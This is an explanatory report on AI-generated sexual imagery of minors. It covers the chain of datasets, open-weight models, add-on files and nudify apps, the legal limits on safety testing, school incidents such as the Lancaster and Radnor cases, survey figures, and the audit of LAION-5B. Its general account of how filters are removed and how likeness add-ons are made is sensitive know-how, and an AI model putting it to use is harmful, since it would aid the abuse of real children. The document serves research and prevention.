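# Sexualized synthetic images of minors: the release and safeguard decisions behind them

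## What the images are and how they come to be made

AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is any sexually explicit picture or video of a person under eighteen made or altered with artificial intelligence. The term covers both wholly invented children and altered photographs of real ones. The cases that have troubled schools since 2023 involve real pupils, and usually a classmate used an app to turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual image. The classmate seldom builds any of the technology involved. The app comes at the end of a chain of datasets, image models, file-sharing sites and app stores, and at each point a company or person decided what to release and what to block.

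### Definitions, and why a fake image harms a real pupil

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), the adult counterpart of CSAM, is an intimate image of an adult that someone made or shared without that person's consent. NCII also requires a real, identifiable person, while some definitions of CSAM include a child who does not exist, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026). American law is narrower than those definitions. According to *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024), the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM as speech, but not faked sexual images of real teenage girls.

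Nudification means using AI to remove or alter the clothing in a photograph. A nudify service is an app, website or chat bot that does this for a user. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) explains that many of these services do much more than alter clothing, so the name is a little too mild.

The images in the school cases depict real children. Victims describe humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image, even when the picture is entirely synthetic. The image can also spread beyond the group that first shared it, and offenders have used fabricated images to blackmail children. In a survey by Thorn, an American child-protection nonprofit, 84% of teenagers and young adults recognized that such images harm the person shown. Some philosophers, writing before the current image generators existed, suggested that sexual material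 involving no real child might be harmless, or might even prevent offences. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject this argument, which in any case does not apply to images of real children.

That survey measured opinion. Research on the psychological effects is at an early stage, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether AI-made images cause a distinct pattern of trauma. The case for calling the act abuse does not depend on that answer. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) treats a child as directly victimized whenever someone uses the child's image or identity in this way. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, say the harm occurs when the image is created, before anyone shares it.

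### Weights, and what a developer still controls

Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, the software works through up to billions of captioned pictures and adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until it can turn random noise, step by step, into a picture that fits a written description. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can run the model and change it.

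With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers. Users send requests through a website or an app, and the provider can refuse a request, check a picture before delivering it, suspend an account or fix a weakness quickly. OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 this way in April 2022, with filtered training data and checks on both requests and results. Researchers later got some explicit pictures past the checks, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) say in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that they know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Hosting allows a provider to control misuse but doesn't guarantee that it will. xAI hosts Grok, and Grok's users produced thousands of sexualized images of women and girls from late December 2025.

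An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer can ask for contact details and require people to accept rules of use, but cannot enforce those rules or see what users do after they download the model. Mai and colleagues list the traces that remain: download counts, the descriptions people attach to altered copies, and sometimes a watermark in the pictures, though studies disagree on whether a watermark survives further training. A separate content filter shipped with the model is a weak barrier because anyone running the software can remove it. The developer's influence therefore lies almost entirely in what it does before release. Training-data filtering, which means removing certain kinds of images before training, has an advantage over a separate filter because it limits the abilities of every downloaded copy, though users can restore those abilities with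 some work.

Fine-tuning changes what a model can produce by training it further on new examples. It has many innocent uses, such as matching an artistic style. A full fine-tune updates the whole model and requires substantial computing power. An add-on file, known as a LoRA, updates only a small part of it. A person can make one from a few images on a home computer and share it with others who use the same base model. The base model's developer has no technical means of preventing any of this. A website that hosts an altered model can delete it, but can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

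### What changed in 2022

Long before diffusion models, anyone with time and practice could fake nude pictures with photo-editing software. From 2017, face-swapping programs automated part of the work, but they required technical skill and often gave unconvincing results. Some products were already easy to use, and one undressing app had more than 95,000 users by 2019. It failed on pictures of men because its training images showed only women, an early sign of how much training data limits what a tool can do.

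In April 2022, DALL-E 2 showed that a model could produce an almost photorealistic picture from a sentence. In August, Stability AI published the weights of a comparable model, Stable Diffusion. According to Kamachee and colleagues, early misuse centred on celebrities. From September, new methods let users teach a model a particular person's appearance from three to five pictures. Other tools made it easier to redraw part of an existing photograph, such as a yearbook picture, and volunteers built interfaces that needed no technical knowledge.

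The targets seem to have shifted accordingly toward people who are not celebrities. Mai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cui, Wu and Zhang of an anonymous message board, in which 55.8% of the people targeted for nudification were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. The studies may have sampled different kinds of users, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### The supply chain

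*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to map eleven kinds of technology behind AI-made intimate images. Kamachee and colleagues focus more narrowly on open-weight models. Together, the two papers describe how a nudified photograph is usually made.

The process begins with a dataset, typically pictures and captions collected from the web with little cleaning. A developer trains a base model on it. If the developer publishes the weights, other people alter the model to specialize in sexual content or in one person's likeness. They upload the result to a model-sharing platform such as Civitai or Hugging Face, where others download it, alter it again and re-upload it. The operator of a nudify service can build a simple website or app around such a model. Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*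 describes these apps as purpose-built for unskilled users, some of them children. Operators find customers through advertisements, referral links, search engines and app stores. The images then spread through chats and social media.

| Stage | Who can intervene | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Its compilers; developers who train on it | Find known abuse images by hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints without anyone viewing the images; leave out adult sexual material |
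| Base model | The developer | Filter, test and add safeguards; choose between hosting the model and publishing its weights |
| Altered model | Police and prosecutors, where making such a tool is a crime | Investigate and charge its makers |
| Model-sharing platform | The platform; its payment companies | Screen uploads and delete files; make payment services conditional on moderation |
| Nudify service | The operator; hosting, sign-in and payment companies; government lawyers | Shut the service, withdraw support from it or sue it |
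| Advertising, search and app stores | The companies that run them | Reject advertisements, block or demote results, remove apps |
| Social media | The platform | Detect and remove images, act on victims' reports, notify the authorities |

Many images don't go through every step of this route. A person with some technical skill can run an altered model at home without using a service. A company that builds an image generator into its own social network, by contrast, controls every step from training the model to distributing the images.

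The link between nudify services and the models they run on is the least documented. The services advertise that they use generative AI but do not specify which model, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has connected services to models. It is reasonable to think that open-weight models power many of these services, but for a particular service, let alone a particular school incident, that is usually an inference. No one has closely studied how pressure at one stage affects the others, for example whether a model-sharing platform's ban leads to fewer apps on sale.

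Kamachee and colleagues see developers and model-sharing platforms as the bottlenecks because there are few of them and very many users downstream. This is a good argument for acting early, though an open-weight developer can do so only once per model.

### Why almost nobody may test for it

Developers test for most dangerous capabilities by prompting a model and examining its output. With CSAM, that test can itself be a crime, because intentionally generating such material is illegal in the United States and federal law has no exemption for safety work.

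*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes what American rules allow different groups to do. AI companies may use the fingerprints of known abuse images but, with narrow exceptions, may not view the images or train on them. Reporting hotlines may hold the material and train detection software on it, but may not test whether a model can generate more. Law enforcement may do all of these things but might lack the money or expertise. Members of the public may do none of them, and university researchers have no general exemption.

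Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, based on 52 interviews, found that legal risk was holding back testing at mainstream AI companies. Arkansas exempts testers from its possession law, but Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the exemption gives no protection against federal charges. Britain has legislated for authorized testing but has not yet put the scheme into operation. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from the industry body Tech Coalition, recommends tests that are both realistic and lawful, which is hard to achieve when testing whether a model can produce this material.

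The restrictions have a purpose, since a test image could depict a real child and offenders might pose as safety staff to exploit an exemption. Kale and colleagues call the existing limits ethical and necessary, even though they want vetted institutions to have a secure way to run evaluations.

Researchers get around the problem by using harmless stand-ins. They mostly want to understand concept combination, or concept fusion, which is a model's ability to merge things it learned from separate images. A model that has learned about children from one set of pictures and about adult nudity from another might combine the two, even with no abuse images in its training data. Kale and colleagues trained diffusion models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in eyeglasses, but none that showed both. Given enough training data, the models still produced blonde people wearing eyeglasses.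 Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that, in a related preliminary result, a model could still generate a child wearing glasses after her team had automatically filtered out about 94% of the training images for a concept such as children.

These experiments are good evidence that deleting abuse images from a dataset does not by itself make a model safe, but much weaker evidence of how readily any given model would produce such images. Mai and colleagues warn that a model's weights may represent abuse images differently from the stand-in content, and that offenders may alter models in ways the experiments do not reproduce.

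Researchers can also inspect a model without having it produce a picture. In one method, they feed random noise through a base model fitted with an add-on file, record the activity inside the model, and use that record to judge whether the file is specialized for CSAM. This could help a platform screen uploads. Researchers have yet to establish whether it works on other kinds of altered model or against people who try to defeat it.

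### Four things a safeguard might reduce

Much of the evidence about safeguards is indirect because direct tests are mostly off limits. It helps to distinguish four outcomes: capability, or whether a model can produce the images at all; ease of access, or how much skill, time and money a person needs to get one; circulation, or how many images people share or hotlines find; and the number of victims.

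Models' capability and people's access to it can change independently. If a developer filters the training data of its next open-weight model, the new model will be less able to produce these images, but access is unchanged if the old model is still online and users can stay with it. Removing an app from a store doesn't make any model less capable, but a fourteen-year-old with no technical skill may not look for another way to make the images.

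Circulation is fairly easy to count but hard to interpret. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline for reports of abuse images, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But one offender can make thousands of pictures of a single child, while a picture shared in one class chat may never reach a hotline. The main American clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Kamachee and colleagues note that those totals also include things like grooming guides, and Stanford found that platforms do not systematically say whether the material they report is AI-made. Quick removal reduces circulation and can spare a victim a great deal of harm, but it happens after the image is made, so it does not by itself show that fewer children became victims.

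UNICEF and its partners surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of eleven countries and estimated that at least 1.2 million children had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. In some countries the figure was 1 child in 25. In Britain, hundreds of under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves said the images were fake or manipulated, according to IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*. Stanford HAI concluded from interviews held between mid-2024 and early 2025 that prevalence in schools was unclear but apparently not overwhelmingly high. These findings can all be true, because school staff hear about the cases that surface, while a survey also picks up children who never told an adult. Surveys still miss children who do not know that an image exists. None of the three findings can show whether a safeguard worked,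 because that would require comparable counts from before and after it was introduced.

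## School incidents and how far they can be traced to a tool

The largest public collection of school cases is a world map that Indicator, a publication that investigates nudify services, launched with the magazine WIRED in April 2026. At launch, it covered 88 incidents in 28 countries, affecting more than 640 children. The entries are based on press articles, and Indicator asks readers to report missing cases. Indicator limited the map to schools to make the cases easier to compare, so it excludes university students, children targeted outside school, and adult victims such as local officials.

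Both totals are too low. Many of the articles give no number of victims, so 640 is a minimum even for the incidents on the map. A few large cases probably account for much of it. Prosecutors in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, identified 59 victims under eighteen, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) describes a case in Iowa with 44 girls. The incident count is also too low because it includes only cases that a journalist heard of and learned enough about to publish. After police began investigating fake images of girls at a Sydney high school, Julie Inman Grant, the head of Australia's online safety regulator, said that such incidents were happening at least once a week in Australian schools, according to ABC's *Deepfake image-based abuse happening at least once a week in schools* (2025). At that rate, Australia alone would have 88 incidents in less than two years.

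The figure of 88 also dates from the day the map opened. Indicator promised to keep updating the map, and new cases have followed. In June 2026, two private schools in the Indian state of Assam suspended three pupils over explicit deepfakes of at least 64 female students and teachers, according to the OECD's *Assam School Probes AI-Generated Deepfake Scandal Involving Students and Staff* (2026). The 64 includes both children and adults, so it cannot simply be added to the 640.

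Encode, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, built a smaller map of the United States, the *Child Deepfake Incident Map*. It combines press reports, of which there were fewer than twenty when Encode wrote the introduction, with accounts that victims submit anonymously through a form. Encode modeled it on a South Korean effort that uncovered more than 500 cases. *Digital Exploitation* (He and Billen, 2025) explains that many victims fear retaliation or further exposure, and a form lets them come forward without speaking to a reporter. However, outsiders can't check what victims submit. The form also collects only basic facts about the place and the people involved, which are of little use for identifying the software.

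The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, is better suited to that purpose because each entry has a field for the system's developer. In the school cases, that field usually holds a generic label. For Lancaster, AI Incident Database's *Victims of deepfake child abuse* lists "deepfake technology developers" and similar phrases, and for a case at a school in Guatemala City it notes that nobody has identified the software. An entry on Australian schools does name a nudify tool, and AI Incident Database's *Victims of deepfake abuse* names an app that someone allegedly used against girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey in 2023. The entries on adults accused of making abuse images with Grok name xAI as the developer. Grok's users deal directly with the company that built the model, so identifying the product is enough to identify the developer, which is not the case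 for nudify apps.

### Four cases

In September 2023, mothers in Almendralejo, a town in western Spain, reported that fake nude pictures of their daughters were circulating. According to AIthropology Lab's *A profile picture was all it took* (2026), the juvenile court found that the makers took the girls' faces from social media profiles, used AI apps to place them on pictures of other people's bodies, and shared the results in two WhatsApp groups. The court held fifteen minors responsible for twenty child pornography offences and twenty against moral integrity. Each received a year of supervised release under an agreed plea, which became public in July 2024.

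The court's description of the apps does not establish which technology they used. Face-swapping programs could put a face on another body before diffusion models existed, whereas many newer tools redraw part of the original photograph. If the court meant its words literally, the apps may have had nothing to do with Stable Diffusion or its successors. The court may equally have described the software loosely, since the distinction made no difference to the charges.

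The Lancaster case involved two fourteen-year-old boys at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school. Scolforo (2026) reports in *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* that they collected pictures of girls from school photographs, yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime calls. Instagram was the main source, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*. The boys exchanged the altered images on Discord, a chat platform. In November 2023 one of them sent an image to a chat room of other pupils, apparently by mistake, and someone contacted the state's anonymous tip line for school safety.

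The tip line passed the complaint to the school. The head later told police that the suspect had denied it, according to court records described by Fortune (2024). The school did not call the police, but parents did in May 2024, and officers then obtained a warrant for a phone. They eventually found 347 images and videos and identified 60 victims, 48 of them pupils at the school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024). One mother told the paper that the school's inaction had allowed the abuse to continue. The AI Incident Database dates the activity from November 2023 to May 2024, which supports her claim, since much of the harm seems to have come after the first warning.

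The head of the school and the president of its board resigned in November 2024, a day after parents sued. Prosecutors brought no charges against the school, because Pennsylvania's duty to report child abuse did not cover harm by one child to another at the time. In March 2026 the two boys admitted 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children, along with other charges. The judge ordered six months of probation, 60 hours of community service and $12,000 for the victims' counselling.

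Even in this case, with a seized phone and two admissions, investigators did not publicly identify the tool. The district attorney referred only to "an artificial intelligence application". Nadeem Bezar, a lawyer for at least ten of the victims, told Scolforo in March 2026 that he expected further legal proceedings to establish which platforms the boys had used. In June, over two and a half years after the first tip, more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued the school and "several unnamed" AI companies, according to *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* (Varona, 2026).

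The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026) describes smaller cases in two public school districts near Philadelphia, relying heavily on parents' accounts. In Council Rock, boys told a principal on 14 March 2025 that a classmate had made fake nudes. The parents say the principal met the accused boy and his father, and that the school waited five days before contacting the police. The district declined to discuss the timing. Police then subpoenaed Snapchat. According to the parents, investigators found images of eleven victims in Snapchat's data, which also led them to a second boy. Both boys were charged with unlawfully disseminating sexually explicit material, and a juvenile court found against both. The district agreed to move them to another school after what the parents' lawyer describes as formal demand letters.

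In Radnor, five girls in their first year of high school learned from boys on 2 December 2025 that a classmate had made sexual videos of them. The district says it contacted the police and child welfare authorities on the day it spoke with the families. The boy acknowledged making videos of the girls, but parents doubt that the videos were as mild as he said. He had deleted the app from his phone, and officers found no videos there. The officers told parents that the police had not subpoenaed the app's operator or any social media company. In January the district told families that a pupil had put "publicly available" photographs into an app that makes pictures appear to move and dance, and that the police had seen no evidence of "anything inappropriate". A week later the police announced a harassment charge over possible AI-made sexualized imagery of numerous juveniles.

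Radnor called the police sooner than Council Rock did, yet investigators in Radnor found far less. There may have been little left to find, but the Radnor case also lacked a subpoena like the one in Council Rock, and without one nobody can say what the videos showed or whether anyone passed them on. Radnor parents also objected that their district treated the matter as off-campus conduct and did not open an investigation under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by May 2026 the district had proposed new rules on deepfakes.

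Radnor is nevertheless the case with the clearest route to the tool. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* quotes messages in which the boy told friends he had spent $250 on the app, which was sold by subscription through Apple's App Store. The store and the developer normally both keep records of such a sale, and these could have shown when he subscribed and perhaps what he uploaded.

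### Where the trail stops

The table lists these four cases alongside three others that are less well documented. "Established" means that a court, prosecutor, police force or school authority has stated the point as a finding. "Alleged" means that it comes from parents, journalists, a party to a case or an incident register. "Unknown" means that no public account settles it.

| Case | Source of the photographs | Type of tool | Underlying model | How the images spread |
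|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almendralejo, Spain, 2023 | Social media profiles: established | AI apps, not named: established | Unknown | Two WhatsApp groups: established |
| Westfield, New Jersey, 2023 | Unknown | A particular nudify app: alleged | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania, 2023–24 | Mainly Instagram, also yearbooks and video calls: established | An AI app, not named: established | Unknown | Discord: established |
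| Guatemala City, 2024 | Social media: alleged | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Council Rock, Pennsylvania, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Snapchat: alleged |
| Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Snapchat: alleged |
| Radnor, Pennsylvania, 2025 | Publicly available photographs: established | App that animates photographs: established; bought in Apple's App Store: alleged | Unknown | Unknown; the district reports no evidence of sharing |

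None of the seven incidents can be traced to a model. Four can be traced to an app, but public accounts point to a particular app only in Westfield and Radnor. In the other three, no tool has been identified. The seven are not a representative sample of the 88 on Indicator's map, but they include some of the most thoroughly reported, so the rest are unlikely to be traced much further. A lawsuit that three Tennessee pupils began in March 2026 does go further. It now alleges that people made sexualized synthetic images of minors with tools from xAI and Stability AI, as Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) notes.

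Several things make it hard to trace these images to a particular tool. A prosecutor who charges a pupil with making or sharing abuse images has to prove what the pupil did, and it hardly matters which software was used. Pennsylvania's term for the Lancaster pictures, "morphed" images, covers any combination of a child's picture with an adult or virtual one, whether made with an old face-swapping program or a new diffusion model. Juvenile courts mostly sit in private, though the judge in Lancaster made an exception. When the accused admit the charges, there is no trial at which an expert would have to explain how the app worked. Even if the police identify an app, they would still need its operator to tell them which model it uses.

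As a result, the school cases alone can't show that a particular developer's release led to a particular child's harm, but they are fairly good evidence of what the makers needed. The pictures were easy for classmates to get, and none of the accounts suggests that a pupil trained or altered a model. Ease of access therefore looks more important in schools than the highest capability available anywhere, although an easy app still gets its capability from some model.

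The Louisiana case shows another way official records can mislead. Before two boys faced charges, the school expelled one of the victims for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making the images, according to Hollingsworth (2026), in *AP report*. Until the charges came, the main disciplinary record of the case was about a girl the images had targeted. The AI Incident Database (2025) entry on the case names Snapchat but gives only generic labels for the image tool.

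### What the surveys measure

He and Billen say that an incident typically begins when a pupil sees an advertisement for a nudify service on a platform such as TikTok or Instagram. The public accounts of the four cases above do not explain how the makers first found their apps, so the best evidence on this comes from Thorn's survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in September and October 2024. Banerji (2025) reports in *More Teens Than You Think Have Been 'Deepfake' Targets* that, among respondents who had made deepfake nudes of others, 71% had found the technology through social media and 53% through a search engine. Respondents could evidently name more than one route.

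Those percentages come from only about 24 people, the 2% of the sample who had made such images, so the 71% represents roughly seventeen of them. It is reasonable to conclude that mainstream platforms were a common way in, but the group is too small to establish whether social media mattered more than search, or by how much. More than half of the group had shared the images with friends or people at school, and 27% had kept them to themselves, though these findings need similar caution. Surveys of victims probably miss a fair number of cases, since victims may never learn of images that were not shared.

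In Thorn's survey, one in 17 respondents said they had been targets, and one in ten of those aged 13 to 17 personally knew someone who had been. The rates behind UNICEF's estimate of 1.2 million children went up to 1 in 25. The two results are closer than they first appear, because UNICEF asked about a single year and about children aged 12 to 17, while Thorn set no time limit and included young adults, so its rate should be higher. Neither survey was restricted to images made by schoolmates. For that reason, and because UNICEF's total is extrapolated from a sample while Indicator's map counts victims whom reporters or officials had already found, the 1.2 million can't be compared directly with the 640 children on the map.

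The newest large survey of American teenagers is from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, and covers a nationally representative sample of 1,314 people aged 13 to 17. Fowler's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, from July 2026, reports that 44% had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated. Nearly a quarter of that group, or about one in ten of all the teenagers surveyed, said it showed them or someone they knew. This is close to Thorn's figure for teenagers who knew a target, although the two surveys measured this differently. The 44% is a poor measure of how many teenagers have seen such images of classmates, because it includes pictures of strangers and invented people and depends on teenagers' ability to recognize AI-generated content.

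Eight percent of the Common Sense sample said they had made AI sexual content (11% of boys and 4% of girls). Under two years earlier, Thorn's figure was 2%. The practice may well have grown, but these figures don't show that it quadrupled, because the surveys used different questions and covered different age ranges. Thorn counted those who had created deepfake nudes of other people, whereas "AI sexual content" can also include images that show no real person. Teenagers may also hide what they have done when surveyed, and some in focus groups told the researchers that the results seemed low.

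Surveys that ask what people have heard about find much larger numbers. In the summer of 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), an American digital-rights group, surveyed 1,316 students, 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents. Forty percent of the students and 29% of the teachers knew of a deepfake showing someone connected with their school in the past school year. But that question covered deepfakes of every kind, which could include a joke video of a teacher. He and Billen report that 15% of students and 11% of teachers knew of an intimate deepfake. The students surveyed for the full report (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) came from public high schools, so the sample excluded students at private schools like the one in Lancaster.

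A whole school can hear about one picture, so asking people whether they know of an incident comes closer to measuring how many schools have had one than how many pupils have been victims. Encode's statement that millions of American high school students know of explicit AI images at their schools is compatible with a far smaller number of victims. Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images* describes a British survey in which almost one in four secondary teachers said that a pupil at their school had made an AI sexual image of a classmate, but several of those teachers could be describing the same event.

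Teachers can also miss incidents. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, November 2026) reported survey data from Education Week's research centre showing that many educators are not well versed in the risk of deepfakes. Staff who know little about the subject are less likely to hear of a case or recognize one, so surveys of school staff may miss some incidents while counting the best-known ones many times over.

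Together, the surveys suggest that a few percent of teenagers know that someone has targeted them, and that a much larger share attend a school where it has happened. In February 2026, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the problem had still not reached epidemic levels in schools. It is harder to tell whether the problem is growing, because no two of these surveys used the same question with the same kind of sample. The closest evidence of a trend comes from Australia, where reports to the regulator of deepfake image abuse of all kinds doubled in eighteen months. Some of that rise could reflect victims learning where to report.

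### The American report totals

News stories often illustrate the growth of the problem with figures from the CyberTipline, the reporting service of the American clearinghouse NCMEC. It received 4,700 reports with some connection to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 440,000 in the first six months of 2025. Hollingsworth describes the 2023 and 2025 figures as numbers of AI-generated abuse images reported to the service, but the totals also include other kinds of reports.

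Sources can also report the same rise in different forms, which can make it look like separate evidence. Colm Gannon, chief executive of the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, told ABC about a 1,325% increase in AI-generated material, which matches the increase from 4,700 to 67,000.

Most of the 2025 jump in AI-related reports to NCMEC came from one company's checks on its training data, so the total for that year is a poor measure of how many new images people made. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that NCMEC had received more than a million of these reports in 2025, and that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found the material while scanning data for training AI. Companies that scan pictures before training a model sometimes find old abuse photographs, and if they report those as related to AI, the total goes up even though nobody has generated anything.

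The totals are an even worse measure of school incidents. Two boys exchanged most of the Lancaster images on Discord, and police learned of the case because parents called. Online services such as social networks file most CyberTipline reports, and they can report only what they detect or are told about.

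## The LAION-5B dataset and the limits of cleaning training data

Two years before Amazon's scans drove up the American report totals, a Stanford researcher found child abuse images in LAION-5B, a training dataset that anyone could download. Stable Diffusion had been trained on parts of it, which raised the possibility that image generators could produce abuse images because they had learned from real ones. Later experiments suggest that deleting those images from the data would solve only a small part of the problem.

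### Billions of links and captions

LAION, a German nonprofit, released LAION-5B in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion image addresses with captions, without the images themselves. To train a model on it, a developer runs a program that downloads whatever images are still at those addresses, and so ends up with copies of any illegal ones.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built the list from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They picked out images that came with alt-text, the short description that screen readers read aloud to blind users, and discarded very small files and very short descriptions. Then they used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image, to drop pairs that did not match, which removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images. For each remaining pair, the list gives the image's web address, caption,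 dimensions and a few scores, including an estimate of how likely the image is to be sexual.

By that estimate, about 3% of the images, or roughly 175 million, were not safe for work. LAION tried to filter out illegal material but chose to keep legal sexual images and labeled them so that users could decide what to do with them. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended the dataset for academic research only. Yet the same paper presents Stable Diffusion, a model released to the public, as an example of what could be done with the dataset, which Stability AI had helped to pay for. Google's developers were more cautious. According to IT World Canada, they audited an earlier, smaller LAION dataset that they had used for their image generator Imagen, found pornography and racist slurs, and judged the dataset unfit for public use.

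### The Stanford search

David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began investigating LAION-5B in September 2023, after someone outside Stanford reported suspicious entries and said that nobody had acted on them. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) set out to measure the role of abuse images in training. The team could not lawfully open the pictures. Instead, as Thiel explained to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, they sent image addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. These fingerprints are perceptual, meaning they stay similar if someone resizes or slightly alters a picture.

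The service accepted about five addresses a second. At that rate, checking the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years, so the team started with the entries that LAION's own software rated most likely to be sexual. They passed any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity permitted to view such material, and its staff removed false matches.

The team then used the confirmed matches to find others. LAION's data included a mathematical description of each picture's content, so the researchers could search for entries with similar descriptions and send those to PhotoDNA as well. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one segment of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 candidates. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of them. Some were duplicates, so the 88 matches represented 43 different images.

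Hash matching can only find pictures that an organization has already identified. To look for unidentified ones, the team ran a classifier from Thorn, which estimates whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse, and sent the highest-scoring results to C3P. They also compared exact-match hashes in the dataset with a list from NCMEC.

The search found 3,226 suspected items, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The other 2,218 include items that nobody had been able to verify, so they were not necessarily false alarms.

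Thiel's report calls the result a "significant undercount". Lists of known abuse images are incomplete, and the search relied on LAION's imperfect software to decide where to look first. About 30% of the links the team checked were dead, and LAION had no set of original pictures to replace them. If the dead links contained abuse images at the same rate as the live ones, the true total would be about 1.4 times the number found. Thiel thought the rate among dead links was probably higher, because hosts have particular reason to take such images down, and told Hendrix that a gut estimate would be two to five times what the team had found.

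Some of the images came from mainstream social media and blogging platforms, many of which scan for known abuse material. Thiel explained that platforms usually scan a picture when someone uploads it. A picture uploaded before a platform began scanning, or before the picture's fingerprint was on any list, can stay online for years, and a crawl of the whole web will collect it. Thiel suggested that platforms scan what they already host.

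### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, a day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2024) complains that it first heard of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months, and that it could have acted sooner with proper notice. The complaint about disclosure is reasonable, but LAION already knew of the risk. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* quotes a message in which LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote that the team had tried to keep out links to illegal images but there was "no guarantee all of them are out."

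Thiel believes that LAION could have caught every known abuse image during the original crawl if it had worked with a child-safety organization. Instead, it relied on its own software and a list of keywords, some poorly chosen. LAION now similarly advises others not to trust automated filters alone and to get lists of fingerprints from expert organizations.

LAION removed tens of millions of other entries along with the links to abuse images. If it had deleted only those links, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of the images' addresses. The cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs. It has a standard version and a stricter one that also leaves out most adult sexual images. People who hold the original can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which few thousand links prompted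 the change. Researchers have since built on the cleaned data, for example in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

LAION found the offending links by comparing fingerprints it had on file from early 2023 with 16.2 million supplied by the IWF and C3P, and with others from Thiel. This method had an advantage over the Stanford search because it could identify abuse images even if their links were now dead. LAION matched and removed 2,236 links. It calls this number a strict upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners, and says claims of many thousands are therefore false.

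The number does not support so strong a conclusion. LAION compared exact fingerprints, which stop matching if any detail of the file changes, so it would have missed resized copies of known images and any image that nobody had yet identified. The lists from C3P and the IWF, two of the world's main hotlines, held 16.2 million fingerprints between them but produced only 1,129 and 18 matches respectively. At least 1,089 of the 2,236 links, nearly half, therefore matched only the fingerprints from Stanford and would have been missed using the hotlines' lists alone.

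Thiel and LAION also disagree about whether LAION should have published the dataset at all. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that a scrape of the entire internet "should have been confined to a research operation". LAION replies that openness allowed Stanford to find the problem, and Thiel agrees that it did. Companies that keep their training data private have avoided this scrutiny. That is one reason outsiders can't easily check the allegation, now part of a lawsuit, that Grok was trained on abuse images. Thiel suspected that other companies' data had the same problem to varying degrees, and Amazon's reports suggest he was right in at least one case.

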